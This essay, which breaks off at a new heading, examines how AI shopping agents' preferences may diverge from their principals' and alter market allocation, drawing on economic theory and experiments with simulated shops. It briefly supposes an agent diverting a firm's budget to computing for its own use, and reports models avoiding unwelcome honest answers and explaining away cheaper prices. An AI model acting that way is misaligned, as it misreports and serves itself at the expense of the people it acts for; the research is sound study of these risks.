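# Whether AI agents with preferences different from humans' would change how markets allocate value

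## Agents, principals and how markets allocate value

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching, negotiating or paying, with little step-by-step direction. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. Long before AI, economists used these terms for estate agents, brokers and managers and the people who hire them, and studied the problem that an agent may not choose as the principal would have. Because a widely used AI agent chooses for millions of people at once, rather than one client at a time as an estate agent does, its preferences could change what sells, what things cost and what firms make.

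In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues trace the appeal of agents to transaction costs, which are the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. They point out that people value an agent for its results, not for the process of compiling prices. People use an agent either to decide better than they would alone, or to decide about as well, perhaps slightly worse, with far less effort. The second motive makes agents harder to evaluate, since a buyer who ends up with a slightly worse gas grill may be satisfied because the agent saved time.

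### How much buying agents do

Published figures on AI shopping measure different things. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from the online fraud-screening company Forter, distinguishes between shop visits that begin with a click in an AI assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent itself placed.

Agents still place very few orders. Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the marketing group Accenture Song, estimated that they made under 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 and thought their share could reach 10% a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Growth is very fast, but from almost nothing. On Forter's network of merchants, agent orders in the five days to Cyber Monday were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, though Forter doesn't give their share of all orders. In the week to 29 November,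 Meta's assistant Muse, introduced only that September, placed 53% of the agent orders on the network, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Because three products placed nine in ten of these orders, there is an obvious risk of correlated errors, which are mistakes that many agents make in the same direction, for instance because they run on the same model.

The broader measures are much larger. TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026) reports a forecast by Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week of Black Friday, 21% of the total. "Influence" is a loose term that would presumably cover a shopper who asks a chatbot about televisions and then buys the set she already had in mind. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) has firmer data on visits. Clicks from AI services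 to US retail sites rose 91% in a year, and those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did. Much of that gap may exist because people who have already narrowed their choice with a chatbot are closer to buying.

Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. So for now, an agent's preferences affect the market mostly through advice that a person can still overrule.

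### What "allocating value" covers

In economics, a chooser's preferences are the ranking of options that its decisions reveal. This definition does not require feelings or consciousness, so software that regularly picks one brand over another at the same price has preferences in this sense.

If a buyer values a quiet vacuum cleaner at $200 and a seller can supply it for $120, any price in between leaves both better off. The $80 difference is the surplus, or the gain from the trade. A price of $150 gives the buyer $50 of it and the seller $30, while a price of $190 gives the buyer $10 and the seller $70, but the same buyer gets the same machine either way. *Economics of Abundance*, a post on the investor's blog Continuations, makes the general point that a price both helps determine who gets a good and splits the gain, but over some range of prices it only splits the gain.

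Suppose an agent instead picks a louder machine, which also costs $120 to supply but is worth only $140 to this buyer. That trade can yield at most $20, which is $60 less than the quieter machine could have yielded, and better haggling can't recover the difference.

"Allocating value" can therefore mean which products win sales, what prices are, how buyer and seller split the gain, or what gets produced. An agent can affect some of these without affecting the others. An agent that bargains badly changes the split and perhaps nothing else. An agent that always picks the same one of two equally good brands does its principal no harm, though it may ruin the other brand's maker. If enough agents pick loud machines, manufacturers will make more of them, and people who shop for themselves may find fewer quiet ones on sale. Of the four, which products win sales is the easiest to test in an experiment,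 and what gets produced is the hardest because firms take years to respond.

### What prices do, and what the welfare theorems promise

CORE Econ, an open textbook, uses the sardine fishermen of Kerala in southern India to illustrate how prices convey information. Crews often brought their catch to a port where the market was already full, so consumers paid more on average and fishermen earned less. With mobile phones, crews could call several ports from the boat and sail to the one with the highest price, where buyers were most short of fish. The price reflected demand, so nobody had to survey buyers. When an agent does the buying, the price reflects the agent's estimate of what its principal wants, and any error in that estimate affects the price that producers respond to.

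Two results known as the welfare theorems describe how well such a system could work. According to the first, a market economy in equilibrium, where prices have adjusted until supply equals demand for every good, is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. This assumes that no buyer or seller is large enough to move a price, that everyone knows what they are buying, and that no trade helps or harms outsiders who have no say in it. An efficient outcome can still be very unequal, even with one person owning nearly everything. According to the second theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a fairly equal one, if a government first redistributes wealth suitably and then leaves prices alone. This requires further assumptions, chiefly that there are no large economies of scale and that people prefer mixtures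 of goods to extremes.

Real markets routinely fail to meet these conditions. A firm with a patent on a drug charges more than the drug costs to make, so some people who would pay what it costs to make go without it. Agents may fix some market failures and cause others. A draft chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) gives the example of job applications, which AI has made so easy to send that many firms report receiving several times as many as in earlier years. Each applicant's software does what its user wants, but the resulting crowding harms everyone.

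The theorems also define "better off" by the preferences that guide purchases. This makes little difference when people buy for themselves. But if agents buy according to their own preferences, a perfectly competitive market would be efficient by the agents' rankings, even though the people who pay for the goods and live with them might all prefer something else. Working out how much this would change prices requires general equilibrium analysis, in which all prices adjust together. Hadfield and Koh take up this question in a theoretical companion to the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues.

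### Three kinds of divergence

Divergence is a gap between what an agent chooses and what its informed principal would have chosen. The word "informed" matters because people may choose without reading the terms. *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026) cites a study that tracked 48,154 visitors to 90 software companies and found that at most 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for even a second. An agent that reads the licence and rejects the software may have served its principal very well, even if the principal would have accepted it. So a difference between what agents and people choose is not enough to show divergence.

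One kind arises when the agent misjudges its principal. Shahidi and colleagues attribute this to people being unable to fully state what they want, and to the agent, which can misread what they do state. The risk grows with the number of things the principal cares about. A house seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about commute, schools, light, layout and a dozen other features. In their 2025 draft, Shahidi and colleagues expected better models to misread people less but to leave much of the gap that comes from wants people cannot put into words. Current agents still have trouble with ordinary goods. Wahba describes a test in which the card company Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion, and many agents failed to ask obvious questions, such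 as whether the television had to work with a games console.

An agent may also serve someone else, such as the company that provides it or a seller. Large retailers now run shopping assistants, and Wahba reports that users of Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than Walmart's average customer. Customers with long shopping lists may be more likely to open Sparky, so the figure does not show that it steers anyone into buying too much. But Walmart profits from larger orders whether or not they suit the customer, and an assistant it designs could come to encourage them.

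In the remaining case, the agent pursues a goal of its own that neither its principal nor its provider chose. For example, it might divert part of a firm's budget to computing time for its own use. Economists have long studied the human version of this problem, in which an employee knows what the boss wants but shirks anyway.

The same bad purchase can have any of these causes. An agent may buy the loud vacuum cleaner because it never asked about noise, because the manufacturer pays its provider a commission, or because the choice furthers some aim it acquired in training. The buyer loses $60 of potential surplus in each case, but the causes differ in who gains, if anyone, and in what would fix the problem. Asking better questions would fix the first problem but wouldn't remove the commission.

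### Collison's case for agents, and the case against

In October 2026, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, made an optimistic argument about AI agents in markets, which Cowen (2026) published in *The economics of agents* on the blog Marginal Revolution. Collison says that a company can put years of thought into the insurance offer at the end of a booking, while the traveller thinks about it for a few seconds, and that the policy typically costs well above the normal rate. He argues that personal agents would give the traveller some of the company's capacity for thought.

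Economic theory supports the idea that small frictions matter. Page cites Peter Diamond's finding that even slight search costs can, under some conditions, let firms charge monopoly prices. Suppose every shop charges the same price and checking another shop takes a dollar's worth of trouble. A shop that raises its price by fifty cents loses no customers, because the trouble of looking elsewhere outweighs the possible saving. Every other shop can do the same, and they can keep raising prices until they reach the level a monopolist would choose. An agent that checks every shop with almost no effort prevents even the first increase.

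Collison then makes his main claim, that agents will act as "a kind of structural subsidy for product quality". He asks how markets would look if people always spent at least ten hours researching a purchase. A hypothetical example shows why "subsidy" is a fair word. Suppose an improvement costs a firm $1 million and would win over any of 100,000 potential buyers who noticed it, at a profit of $30 each. If one buyer in ten compares products, the improvement brings in $300,000, and the firm should spend the money on advertising instead. If agents compare products for nine in ten, it brings in $2.7 million. Collison adds that reliable information about quality should become more valuable, since agents can absorb far more of it than people can.

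Cowen is less sure about much of the rest. Coupons work badly if every agent hunts them down, and people who forget to cancel subscriptions currently subsidise those who remember, but he does not know who would gain or lose overall once this ends. He also does not know whether agents would concentrate demand by all choosing the same best product, or spread it by learning how tastes differ and serving each one. He expects some prices to become more volatile as sellers' agents collude for a time and the collusion then breaks down.

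Much of the argument, as Collison acknowledges, depends on agents being loyal to the consumer. He suspects that loyalty will be the winning commercial strategy. This seems plausible where buyers can tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one, and doubtful elsewhere. Page describes "credence goods", such as car repairs, whose quality the customer struggles to judge even afterwards. An agent's advice looks like one of these, because a buyer who never saw the alternatives cannot easily know that a better one existed. Researchers, however, can and do test agents for loyalty directly. Collison also has a stake in the outcome, though that is no reason to think him wrong. Yang reports in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that his company, Stripe, has taken a leading position in handling agents' payments.

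There are two reasons to doubt his conclusion. First, agents may optimise for something other than the buyer's benefit, even if nobody intends it. Second, Shahidi and colleagues expect sellers to exploit agents' decision rules, much as some websites game search rankings. The subsidy would then go to whoever writes the product page that agents respond to best.

Agents may also buy what is already dominant. A famous brand has more reviews and more text about it, and an agent that treats volume as evidence will keep choosing it. This is sometimes sensible, because popularity is a fair clue to quality when a buyer has no better one, and because network goods, such as money or a software standard, are worth more to each user the more others use them. The worrying case is deference, where an agent chooses an established option even though the other information does not favour it. Deference would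 help incumbents, which is nearly the opposite of what Collison hopes for.

Sales figures alone will not show which account is right, because one brand's share could rise under either. The accounts make different predictions about what happens when an unknown company releases a better product. Agents should switch to it sooner than people would if Collison is right, but stay with their current brand if they defer.

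## Why an agent's choices differ from its principal's wishes

An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still buy the wrong thing, because the instructions may leave out something its principal cares about. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she hadn't thought to rule out.

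### Instructions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, to a contract. A complete contract would set out what each side must do in every circumstance, and in practice nobody can write one. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions and contracts have gaps for much the same reasons. The people who write them cannot foresee every case, and covering the cases they do foresee takes time and money. Some things that matter are also hard to pin down. A court may be unable to verify that a builder took care, and a designer may not know how to teach a system what care is.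 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them.

Human agents cope with gaps in their contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects that if she broke it, she would pay for the damage, lose her good name or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

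Language models have narrowed this gap since 2018 because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people usually mean. A current shopping agent probably doesn't need to be told to avoid broken headphones. But common sense can only supply the terms on which most people agree, such as keeping the vase intact, and people differ about whether saving $200 is worth a night in an airport. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same contract theory to language models and still treats complete specification as infeasible.

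Contract theory also gives designers a reason to be careful about what they reward. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying an agent for easily measured results can draw effort away from other results, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend the point to AI. In shopping, price is easier to measure than suitability, so a designer who rewards an agent heavily for finding low prices may get one that is worse at everything else.

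### A truthful adviser that is no help

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models a subtler problem, in which the agent is honest and well informed. A user exchanges messages with an AI and then makes a choice. Her payoff depends on her choice, the facts and how burdensome the conversation was. The AI's payoff depends on the facts and the conversation, but not on her choice or its outcome. Developers often evaluate chatbots in a similar way, by whether an answer seems correct, relevant and helpful when the user reads it.

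In the worked example, the user chooses between two products. Product A is safe and worth 0 to her. Product B may have either of two features, each independently with probability one half. B is worth 2 to her if it has both features and −1 otherwise. Without advice, B is worth ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−1) = −¼ on average, so she buys A.

The AI knows which features are present, but it can report on only one and is not allowed to lie. Its reward is the amount by which its message would improve her expected payoff if she took it at face value. If it reports that a feature is missing, she stays with A and the reward is 0. If it reports that a feature is present, B looks like an even bet between 2 and −1, worth ½ on average, so the reward is ½. The AI therefore reports a feature that is present whenever there is one.

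B has a feature in three of the four equally likely cases, but is a good buy in only one of those three. So when the buyer hears that B has a feature, B is worth (2 − 1 − 1) / 3 = 0 on average, the same as A. She gains nothing from the advice, even though all of it is true and she knows how the AI decides what to report. If asking takes her any time, it leaves her worse off.

An AI that always reported on the first feature, present or not, would do better. Half the time the feature would be present and B would be worth ½, so the advice would be worth ¼ on average. Biased selection of which fact to report removes all of that value in this example. If B were instead worth 3 with both features, the biased advice would be worth ¼, compared with ½ for the unbiased advice.

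Users may try to correct for an agent's leanings, but this can also go wrong. In another example from Immorlica and colleagues, an AI that drafts emails avoids humour unless the user asks for it strongly, so a user who slightly prefers a funny email to a formal one learns to exaggerate. This works if those are the only two options. But if the AI can also write a professional and fairly funny email, which she would like best, her exaggeration leads it to pass that one over. Similarly, a shopper who tells an agent that $100 is her absolute limit, to stop it suggesting things at $150, may never hear about an excellent product at $105.

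### Whether models have preferences of their own

In these examples, the agent's leanings come from a reward that somebody chose. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that this is generally true, because an AI, unlike an employee, has no values of its own, only the objectives that people program into it, perhaps badly. Others have found signs that training also gives models preferences that nobody intended.

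Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of them, showing each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer. They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering, and the model chooses x over y with probability

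P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the gap between two outcomes' average utilities into the probability that the model chooses the first over the second. That probability is 50% when the averages are equal and 84% when the first is one standard deviation higher. If a model chose haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well.

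Utility functions fit the models' choices better as the models got larger. The largest models had preference cycles, picking A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models also had more similar utilities, probably because their training data overlap. Some rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

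Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, retested GPT-4o's ranking of countries with different answer options. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model again favoured some countries over others, but on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint every time. They also gave five models opinion-survey questions and found that trivial changes, such as listing the answers in reverse, often moved responses by more than the typical difference between countries. Prompting the models to answer like people from a particular country also worked poorly. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the models' answers were about twice as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other.

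These findings conflict less than they seem. Including a neutral option is a fair way to test whether GPT-4o values lives unequally, but someone buying one television has to pick one. A forced choice reasonably imitates a purchase between close substitutes, where even a slight preference can decide every sale, but it is a poor guide to what an agent does when one product is clearly better. The sensitivity to format is the more serious objection, because product pages also vary in format.

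Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, reviewed both sides and judged that there was too little evidence to treat AI agents as textbook consumers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) have since added evidence in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They made 20 models carry out whichever task they picked, so that the choice had a consequence. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The trend in cycles was weaker on workplace tasks once the researchers left out models that mostly picked by position. A model would typically choose its most favoured type of question over its least favoured 97% of the time.

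Several of the shared dislikes could affect how an agent shops. All 20 models tended to avoid requests for product recommendations and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Many chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. An agent with these leanings might compare too few products or fail to tell its principal that a favored product is bad, but Wang and colleagues did not test for either. They showed that models have preferences, but without a human comparison group they could not measure how far those preferences are from people's.

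A model may rank outcomes consistently without working towards the ones it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. This is evidence against the idea that models work towards the outcomes they rank highly. It is less reassuring about purchases, where the choice itself affects the market.

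Other results from 2026 are also split on how consistently models choose. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly free of cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), but the preferences behind them may not suit the person whose money is being invested. By contrast, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a voting problem in two logically equivalent wordings. One option received 4.3% of responses with one wording and 68.8% with the other.

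The most relevant inconsistency for shopping is in how models judge other people's preferences. If a model estimates that a woman would pay $80 for one lamp and $50 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $30 to swap the second lamp for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested such judgements in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) and found that no single utility function fits them faithfully. So an agent could buy a different lamp depending on which question its software gives the model.

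It seems that current models rank options quite consistently while the format stays fixed, but that the ranking can change when the format does. This consistency does little to protect buyers, because sellers write the product descriptions.

### Telling an agent and showing it

A loyal agent with no preferences of its own would still have to learn what its principal wants. Ellis and Huang tested two ways for an AI to learn this. They paid 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, and then to write instructions that would let an AI make similar choices for them. Participants had a reason to write carefully, since the AI's picks could determine their bonus. They then made 13 new choices, which one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted from their earlier choices and another predicted from their instructions.

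The copy of Claude that saw a person's earlier choices predicted that person's decisions correctly 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy that read written instructions and 65% for Claude with no information about the person. Seeing two earlier choices was enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions, provided those choices came from the less obvious lottery pairs. Some of the errors presumably reflect people's own inconsistency, which no agent could predict.

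The instructions seem to be weak because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote a description of each person from the same 13 choices, predictions based on it were right 73% of the time, though its descriptions were more than six times as long as the human ones. The instructions worked worst for people whose choices departed from standard economic theory. For example, someone might take a sure sum over an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. The theory rules this out because the second pair only divides both probabilities by four, but the pattern is common and hard to state as a rule. Each additional reversal of this kind lowered the accuracy of predictions based on the instructions by about 4 percentage points, and of those based on the choices by less than 3.

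People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The choices worked better for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one method, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. An app that lets users decide how to instruct their agent would leave many of them with the worse method.

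Most shopping involves more attributes than a choice between lotteries. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) ran 720 conversations in which a buyer's agent shopped for wireless headphones from a seller's agent. In half, the buyer's agent had a description of its principal, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar matters, but no budget. In the other half, it had only a budget of between $50 and $500 and instructions to keep it secret. Another AI then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

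The descriptions strongly shaped the agents' behaviour. The student's agent deliberated over whether a $40 upgrade was worthwhile, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications. A principal would want this, but it also revealed the budget. For each extra dollar that the researchers had in mind when they wrote a description, the estimate of the budget rose by $1.00. With a secret budget and no description, it rose by only 21 cents. Removing every personal detail from the conversations afterwards barely helped. The estimate still rose by 93 cents, so the way the agent shopped also gave information about the budget. A buyer who tells her agent enough to choose well may therefore also show the seller how much she is willing to pay.

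The near-perfect figure warrants some caution because the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played buyer, seller and reader, and may be unusually good at interpreting itself. The researchers also assigned the budgets to the descriptions, so the experiment did not test whether real students and audiophiles have those budgets. Three descriptions meant to suggest a $300 budget produced average estimates ranging from $290 to $480.

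### What better models would change

More capable models already show fewer preference cycles, so contradictory choices should become less common as models improve. Agents in Visa's test failed to ask whether a television had to work with a games console, which also looks like a mistake that better models will stop making.

Wishes that people cannot put into words are a harder problem. An agent can infer some of them by studying past purchases or asking a few well-chosen questions. But Ellis and Huang also fitted a conventional economic model of risk-taking to the same 13 choices, and it predicted 75% of the later ones, about as many as Claude did. This suggests that a cleverer AI could learn little more from those choices. Past choices also include the buyer's mistakes. If she has accepted every software licence, her agent will learn that she accepts them all, even if accepting some of them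 was a mistake.

In the example of the two products, a more capable adviser would not help the user, because the adviser already knows all the facts and makes no errors. She needs an adviser that is rewarded differently. Immorlica and colleagues mention the possibility of waiting until the user has acted before judging satisfaction. Such feedback would take longer to collect than a rating at the end of a chat, which may discourage developers from relying on it.

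Preferences that models acquire in training could become a bigger problem as models become more capable. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences and were more averse to tedious work. Developers can train against a preference once they know about it. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, reduced a model's political bias by retraining it to match the views of a simulated citizens' assembly. But some preferences may go unnoticed, because a principal has no reason to complain if an agent always picks the same brand from several equally good ones.

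Finally, an agent may have to answer to several parties who want different things, such as a couple buying a sofa, or a shopper and a provider that earns a commission. LaCroix argues that institutions have to decide whose interests should count, and that specifying objectives better or making systems easier to monitor does not settle this. A more capable agent would only be better at serving whichever party it already favours.

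## What AI agents choose when they shop

If a shopper asks only for "a good mousepad", her agent has to decide how much price, ratings and looks should count. Researchers have built simulated shops to find out how agents do this. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed of these experiments.

### A shop with eight products

The mock shop shows eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings in categories from toilet paper to washing machines. The agent gets a screenshot and an instruction to choose whatever would suit a typical person. It can't open product pages, so the experiment tests how an agent chooses but not how it searches.

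Real shops tend to put popular products near the top, which makes it hard to tell whether a product sells because of its position or its quality. Allouah and colleagues avoided this problem by generating 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also gave randomly chosen products one of three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) or a warning that only a few were left.

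They then estimated the effect of each feature with a conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice. Every product j gets a score,

Uj = position + label + βprice ln(pricej) + βrating ratingj + βreviews ln(reviewsj) + θj

where θj stands for everything else about the product, such as its brand and picture. The probability that the agent chooses it is

P(j) = exp(Uj) / Σk exp(Uk)

with the sum running over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the Overall Pick label adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a sale by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. With the label its odds are 2.9 to 9, which is a 24% chance.

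The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning. These models are now well behind the best, so the exact numbers are dated. However, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report effects in the same directions on a poster for a newer version of the study, which used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

### Position, labels and price

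The table shows the model's estimate of how much more a seller could charge, without losing sales, if its product gained each advantage listed on the left.

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Overall Pick label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

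The largest figures are extrapolations, since the experiment rarely doubled a price. Still, a place in the top row was worth more to Claude Sonnet 4 than an extra 0.1 stars and twice as many reviews combined.

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Position also mattered when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so the screenshot was not the cause. Telling the agents to ignore position made no clear difference for Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect for Gemini.

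People, like AI agents, favour products listed near the top, even though nobody wants a product because of its position. Favouring top listings therefore doesn't by itself show that agents choose differently from people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of inspection by less. Unlike people, they were most likely to skip listings in the middle. Position affected their final choices mainly when they were set to do little reasoning.

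Since Allouah and colleagues tested models without extended reasoning, the position effects they found are probably larger than those for an agent that thinks for longer. Such an agent might be less swayed by position than the person it shops for would be. But reasoning costs money, and the provider may decide how much reasoning the agent does for a small purchase such as toothpaste.

The Sponsored label lowered a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 8% and 9%, depending on the model. Advertising could still be worthwhile, because it usually also buys a better position. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller could offset the label by cutting its price 8%, so the label did little harm compared with the benefit of moving up a row.

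The Overall Pick label raised the same 10% chance to 24% for Claude, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini. With the plain text list, the chance rose to more than 55% for every model. People respond to such endorsements too, and following one is sensible if the shop awards it on merit. But the experiment assigned the label at random, so these agents were relying on a label that carried no information about the product. A real shop could presumably exploit this by endorsing whichever products earn it the most money.

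The agents responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers are estimated to when choosing between brands. A 1% price rise reduced a product's sales by about 1.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and by 2.2% with Gemini. When the prompt said that the user was price sensitive and told the agent to ignore position, the reductions grew to 5.6%, 9.2% and 6.6% respectively. These additions also removed nearly all of the Overall Pick label's effect on Claude and GPT-4.1.

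Allouah and colleagues also gave the agents simpler tests with a right answer. In one, the eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one 64% of the time and GPT-4.1 9% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 almost always chose it. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 72% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 29% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Some agents had not noticed the difference, while others noticed it and explained it away, for example by calling the lower price a display error or saying they preferred the "standard" price.

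The comparison with humans matters less here, because no informed principal would pay more for an identical product. At 1%, though, little money is at stake, and newer models generally made fewer of these mistakes.

### Which products sell, and what happens after an update

To estimate market shares, Allouah and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per category, changing only the products' positions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. The Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers never sold.

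This concentration may not be a mistake. The agents were shopping for the same "typical person" every time, so a perfectly consistent adviser would have recommended the same stapler in all 1,000 trials. Human demand is spread out partly because people want different things. Agents would concentrate demand needlessly if they ignored those differences, or if their users never mentioned them. The second seems quite likely for staplers, since few people will describe in detail what they want from one.

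Updating the model can also shift sales. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, so Allouah and colleagues repeated the trials with the same products at the same prices. A Fitbit Versa watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, a Kenmore washing machine lost 26 and a mousepad lost 16. Office lamps and toilet paper each had a new bestseller. The model's slight preference for products in the bottom row became a clear preference for those in the top row.

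Both versions were choosing for the same imaginary person, so unless the products were about equally good, at least one version often failed to pick what suited her best. If the products were about equally good, the update did not hurt shoppers, but a manufacturer that depended on this model's users would have lost much of its business overnight for reasons unrelated to its product. It would also have had no obvious way to respond, since cutting the price or improving the watch would not address the cause.

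### Rewriting a product title

A seller could, however, try to write for the new model. To test this, Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and had GPT-4.1 act as its seller's agent. They gave it the page, the product's features and every competitor's sales, and it suggested a new title without inventing any features. They then repeated the same 200 trials with only that title changed.

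The new title raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product and model, but a few gains were very large. One mousepad gained 22 points with GPT-4.1. Its old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and continued with a long list of uses, while the new one began with its size and material, followed by its non-slip and waterproof features. With the same new title, the mousepad gained 5 points with Claude and a statistically insignificant 2 points with Gemini.

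Shahidi and colleagues predicted that sellers would exploit agents' decision rules, and this shows how easily they might do it. But a clearer title also helps buyers. With the old title, a person skimming the page might have missed that the mousepad was waterproof, and the study did not test whether the new title would also have attracted more human buyers. Only one seller in each category could rewrite its title, and if all eight did, some of the gains would presumably cancel out.

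### When looking things up is costly

The mock shop shows every fact on the screen. Elsewhere, an agent may have to open pages or request data, which takes time and computing power. Wadi and Ma studied this in a second experiment, Tool-Lab, which Nordqvist (2026) describes in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*. Eight models shopped for coffee and had to request each piece of information separately, including the package weight. In some sessions, each request carried a simulated charge of $10.

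| Goal given to the agent | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price by weight | 94% | 83% |
| Vaguer wording | 89% | 29% |

The percentages show how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price. When the goal was vague and requests were costly, they often didn't ask for the weight, which they needed to work out the unit price. They also tended to skip the cents, which the experiment listed separately from the dollars. Because that split is artificial, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field. Models still sometimes skipped the weight.

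Few people would pay $10 to learn the weight of a bag of coffee, because the answer is unlikely to save them that much, so the fall to 29% is not as bad as it looks. If the shopper had to pay the charge, the agents that skipped the request served her well, and those that kept paying to find the lowest unit price may have wasted her money.

But the same charge had a much smaller effect when the goal was specific. When information is costly, the wording of a request seems to largely determine which facts an agent checks. A shopper who forgets to mention unit prices might get a confident recommendation from an agent that never looked at the weight. In practice, the provider may also pay for checking, and would then have a reason to prefer an agent that checks less than the shopper would like.

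Agents sometimes guess at what they have not checked. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) describes an agent shopping for children's Star Wars clothes under $50. It could see only short excerpts from two listings, neither of which gave a price, and it chose Walmart's over eBay's because it thought Walmart "more likely to have under-$50 pricing". Another agent chose a rug from Home Depot over one on eBay, partly because it expected Home Depot to show a clear price. These guesses are reasonable given what the agents had seen, and a person in a hurry might well make them too, but they favor a retailer for its reputation when the agent could have found the price with one more click.

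### Taking the first offer

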